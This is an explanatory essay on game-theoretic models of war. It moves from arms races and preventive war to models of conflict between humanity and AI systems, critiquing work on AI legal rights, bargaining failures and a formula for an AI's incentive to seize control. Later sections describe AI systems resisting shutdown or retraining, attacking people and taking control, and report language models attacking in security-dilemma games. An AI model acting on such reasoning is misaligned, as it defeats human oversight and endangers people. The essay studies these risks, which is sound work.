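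Talking can help prevent an arms race, even though every state wants its rival to think it peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which states with very low or very high costs of arming send a conciliatory message, and those in between send an aggressive one. The states in between are willing to send the aggressive message because they most want to know what the other side will do, and they learn this from the exchange. The states that send conciliatory messages then have either very low or very high costs, and this gap stops the spiral. The chance of an arms race can fall from 100% to almost zero.

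Talking helps only if states that would arm whatever happens are very rare, since they send conciliatory messages too. In 1935, for example, Hitler agreed to a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect it. Talking also doesn't help when the first-strike advantage is so large that both sides would attack a peaceful rival.

Talking doesn't solve the problem of preventive war either, because the two sides in that model already understand each other. The declining state needs a promise that the rising state will still have reason to keep when it is stronger. One solution is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. In the earlier example, suppose it transfers enough to keep its rival's later chance of winning at 0.55 and concedes 95% of the first period's prize. It then gets 5 in total, compared with 3 from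 war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others gain some too, which reduced the incentive to attack them.

Such transfers can create the same problem in reverse if they make the recipient much stronger. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and this led to the Winter War. Fearon later showed, in work Powell discusses, that bargaining over such territory need not lead to war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger is greatest when the territory includes something like a mountain pass, which can greatly improve a state's chance of winning a war but cannot be handed over a little at a time.

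## Security dilemmas between humans and AI systems

Some recent models of war pit humanity against an AI system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law each side would do best to attack the other. They think giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have could make peace more attractive.

### Why both sides attack

The argument concerns AI systems that reason strategically, have moderate power and have goals that conflict with people's. People can no longer reliably control such systems, but the systems cannot reliably overpower humanity. The argument does not cover systems with near-total control, since they may need nothing from people.

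Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner may shut it down or retrain it, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the owner's goals better. The system then has a reason to resist. Because governments would back the owner, the system also has a reason to disempower anyone else who might intervene.

In the model, each side either attacks, meaning it tries to permanently disempower the other, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. Shutting down or retraining the AI system counts as an attack. The AI system's payoff is listed first in each cell.

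| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They get that order by assuming that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that attacks destroy some resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one.

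This result does not require fear. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, each side would leave a peaceful rival alone, but here an attack would pay even against a rival that could never strike back, because the attacker gains by seizing what the rival has. Neither side needs to care about relative power to want to do this.

If attacking a peaceful rival yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, mutual peace would also be an equilibrium. Each side would do better not to attack as long as it thought the other's chance of attacking was below one third. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation might be a game of this kind. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such problem to solve. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy, but is not evidence that conflict is the default.

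Treating humanity as a single player also conflicts with part of their argument. They note that a company that shuts down an AI system keeps the benefits, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on others. A unified humanity would count that risk as a reason not to attack. The equal payoffs are also questionable, because replacing an old model is routine for a company, while the system would have to defeat everyone who might come to the company's aid.

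### A right against deletion

Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not deter an AI system that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose. They then consider giving the system a legal right not to be deleted or have its goals changed, while leaving people free to make it work mostly for them.

In the model, this changes only the outcome in which people are aggressive and the system is not. The system now gets 1,500 instead of 0, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. War is no longer an equilibrium, because the system does better by obeying than by attacking, which would give it 1,000. People do better by exploiting the system than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

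This peace is fragile. With 5,000 to divide, the right has to transfer more than 1,000 to the system and leave people with more than 3,000, so any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no transfer would work. The peace also depends on exploitation, since a system that people left alone could get 5,000 by attacking them.

People might also withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the system comes out of their own share. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a bargaining model of war to examine such commitment problems. Goldstein thinks they are especially likely between people and AI systems because AI capabilities may rise rapidly and in jumps. In Powell's account of preventive war, too, the danger comes from sudden shifts in power. Goldstein adds that the two sides may lack focal points, which are limits on fighting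 that both would recognise without negotiation.

He also expects the two sides to misjudge each other, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Suppose they dispute a resource worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the system thinks it would win with probability 0.7, it will demand at least 0.6. If people put the system's chance at 0.3, they will also demand at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. If both sides put the chance at 0.5, each would accept as little as 0.4, and an even split would satisfy both.

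Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping how far they improve, making AI systems more like humans, and giving them a place in democratic institutions. Better measurement would help prevent misjudgement, and a cap would help prevent sudden shifts in power. The case for political participation is less clear, and in his work with Salib he considers political rights for AI systems probably unnecessary.

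### Trade instead of a truce

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Each side gets a payoff of 3 from a deal like this, and a side that cheats has to pay compensation, so neither gains by cheating.

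A single deal is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can keep making deals unless one attacks. This trade counts as growth, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful rival.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from conflicts between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the proposal more plausible, but neither group in either case could replace the other's workers by copying itself.

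Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights can make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. Their final payoffs do not support this. Against a side that attacks, attacking yields 1,000 and trading yields 0, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The rights have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If peaceful trade gives each side a total of 6,000, a side should still attack when it puts the chance of being attacked above one half. If the total is only 5,100, the threshold falls to one eleventh.

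Expectations therefore matter as much as payoffs. This helps answer the objection that no law would restrain parties with so much at stake. Salib and Goldstein reply that law could act as a Schelling point, an option each side chooses because it expects the other to choose it. In a stag hunt, that shared expectation may be enough for both sides to cooperate.

### How long trade would keep the peace

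The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that later deals count as much as earlier ones. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more deals. But if γ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only when γ is above 0.9994. When γ is 0.99, even an endless series is worth only 300. γ could be above 0.9994 if deals were very frequent, since little time would pass between them. Otherwise each deal would have to be worth much more than 3.

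The model also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, regardless of how much it has already earned by trading. More plausibly, an attacker would keep its earlier gains, so only the prospect of future trade could deter it. Suppose people's work will be useful to the AI system for another 2,000 deals, worth 3 each, or 6,000 in total, without discounting. The system trades at first, but after 334 deals the remaining ones are worth only 4,998, less than the 5,000 it would get by attacking, so it attacks. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack before then.

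Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a series of deals with no fixed end, and that the rights would stop protecting people in the long run if human work became worthless to AI systems. They reply that human work could keep its value for a long time, because even a worker who is worse at everything can have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that the worker gives up less than others do by performing it.

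Suppose an AI system can make 100 doses of vaccine or pack 100 crates in an hour, while a person can make 1 dose or pack 10 crates. If the system gives the person half a dose for each crate packed, the person gets 5 doses for an hour's work instead of making 1. The system also gains 5 doses, because it gives the person 5 but can make 10 in the time it would have spent packing those crates.

Trade based on comparative advantage can benefit both sides, but the system may still gain more by seizing resources. If the land and electricity that support the person could run a second copy of the system, taking them would produce another 100 doses an hour. As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, people are then safe only if the system would lose enough by taking their resources. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing that loss by setting up a mechanism that would destroy valuable resources after an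 AI takeover. This would be a threat of blocking.

Another objection is that AI systems would use their new wealth to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights would give AI systems a stake in peace. The rights would also make legal penalties effective, because a system with property has something to lose.

They also mistakenly claim that positive-sum rights avoid the trap in which a declining power attacks a rising one, which they call a zero-sum phenomenon. In the earlier example of preventive war, peace was worth more in total than war, yet the declining state attacked because it could not rely on its rival's later promises. Trade could put people in the same position if it strengthened AI systems much faster than it strengthened people. Both sides would gain absolute power, but the change in relative power could still give people a reason to attack.

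### A system that wants only to keep running

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves out the contest over resources. His AI system earns a reward r in each period until people shut it down, which they do with probability p per period. It can also take control, at a one-off cost C, and never face shutdown again. An attempt to take control always succeeds. The system's confrontation incentive is the value of taking control at once minus the value of cooperating:

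Δ = [γr/(1 − γ) − C] − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. Taking control is then worth 99 − C and cooperating is worth 50.25, so the system gains by taking control if the cost C is below 48.75. If γ is 0.9 and p is 10%, C has to be below about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, the system would not take control even if C were 0 and the chance of shutdown in each period were 50%.

Saklakov then lets people respond. In his payoff table, people's payoff comes first.

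| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | High, high | Very low, value of taking control |
| People shut it down first | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

He concludes that a peaceful equilibrium can exist if Δ is negative, because trust and cooperation are then best responses to each other. If Δ is zero or positive, he concludes that conflict is the only equilibrium. People try to shut the system down because they expect it to betray their trust, and the system fights because it expects them to try to shut it down.

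The payoffs do not fully support the second conclusion. When Δ is zero, the system gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, so trust and cooperation still form a Nash equilibrium, though a precarious one. When Δ is positive, the result depends on the "low" payoff the system gets from fighting people who are already shutting it down. If that payoff is below 0, the system would rather accept shutdown. But people would rather trust a system that does not fight, and a system they trusted would fight. In the only equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, and the outcome is sometimes peaceful.

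A larger problem is that Δ stays the same whether or not people trust the system. Saklakov recognises that the incentive could depend on what the system expects people to do, but he holds it fixed. If trust meant that people would never shut the system down, p would be 0 and the formula would give

Δ = −C − r.

If the chance of shutdown, p, were zero, a system that took control would lose C and a period's reward to remove a danger that did not exist. So even a system with no concern for people would cooperate if it expected them to leave it running. It would also cooperate if p were small enough. If γ is 0.99 and C is 10 periods' reward, Δ is negative when p is below about 0.12%.

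People may be unable to make a credible promise not to shut the system down, and keeping it would mean giving up an important safeguard. Even a credible promise might not be enough, because the model's assumption that the system earns the same reward whether or not people control it may be false. If taking control raised its reward by 10%, a system with a γ of 0.99 would take control whenever the cost was below 8.9, even if it faced no risk of shutdown.

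Assuming instead that an attempt to take control can fail, and that failure means shutdown, favours peace. With γ at 0.99, p at 1% and a cost of 1, the system would need a chance of success above about 52%. Saklakov suggests that strong institutional controls could make Δ negative by raising the cost or lowering the chance of success. For aligned systems, he assumes that confrontation costs more than the system could gain, so their peacefulness follows from the definition.

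### Language models as players

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a repeated security dilemma against copies of themselves. In each period, a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking a peaceful player as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, worst, doing nothing while the other attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but players in the basic version did not know this.

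Three other versions each changed one thing. One added a third player, one told the players there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them send public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. His results imply the following shares of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
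| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Google's Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Anthropic's Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 basic games that ended in an attack, 51 ended in the first period. One player attacked alone in 25 of the 52, and both players attacked in the other 27.

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect, and even Sonnet always ended up attacking. Game theorists explain this by backward induction. In the last period, a player has no future peace to lose by attacking, so each expects the other to attack. Neither then has a reason for restraint in the period before, and the same argument applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The models often gave this argument when explaining their choices. The result also matters for the proposal for trade,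 because an AI system that knew when its owner would retire it would know which deal was the last.

The effect of a third player is harder to interpret because one attack ends the game, so adding a player makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If two copies of GPT-5 Mini each attack with probability one half, war breaks out in 75% of games, and with three copies it would break out in 87.5%. The observed 95% is not clearly different from 87.5% in a sample of only 20 games. Sonnet's rise from 0% to 30% is better evidence that the third player changed the models' behaviour.

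Messages reduced conflict, but almost all of the reduction came in the first period, when 33 games with messages ended in an attack, compared with 51 without. The players could not read each other's messages until the second period, so Chupilkin's explanation, that messages let them signal their intentions and reciprocate, cannot account for most of the reduction. Perhaps the prospect of talking later made the models more willing to wait, or the mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative.

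A text game can show how models respond when the description of a situation changes, but this one cannot show that an AI system would attack people to protect its own goals, because the prompt supplied the goals and losing had no consequences for the models. Both players were also AI systems, so the experiment does not test how people and AI systems would treat each other. Chupilkin cautions that the models' explanations are generated text, not a direct view of their reasoning.

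The prompt was also ambiguous, because it ranked the outcomes without specifying whether payoffs added up over time. If they did, and peace was worth 3 per period and a surprise attack 5, two periods of peace would be better than an immediate attack. If only the final period counted, attacking would always be better. Some of the differences between models may come from how they interpreted the rules.
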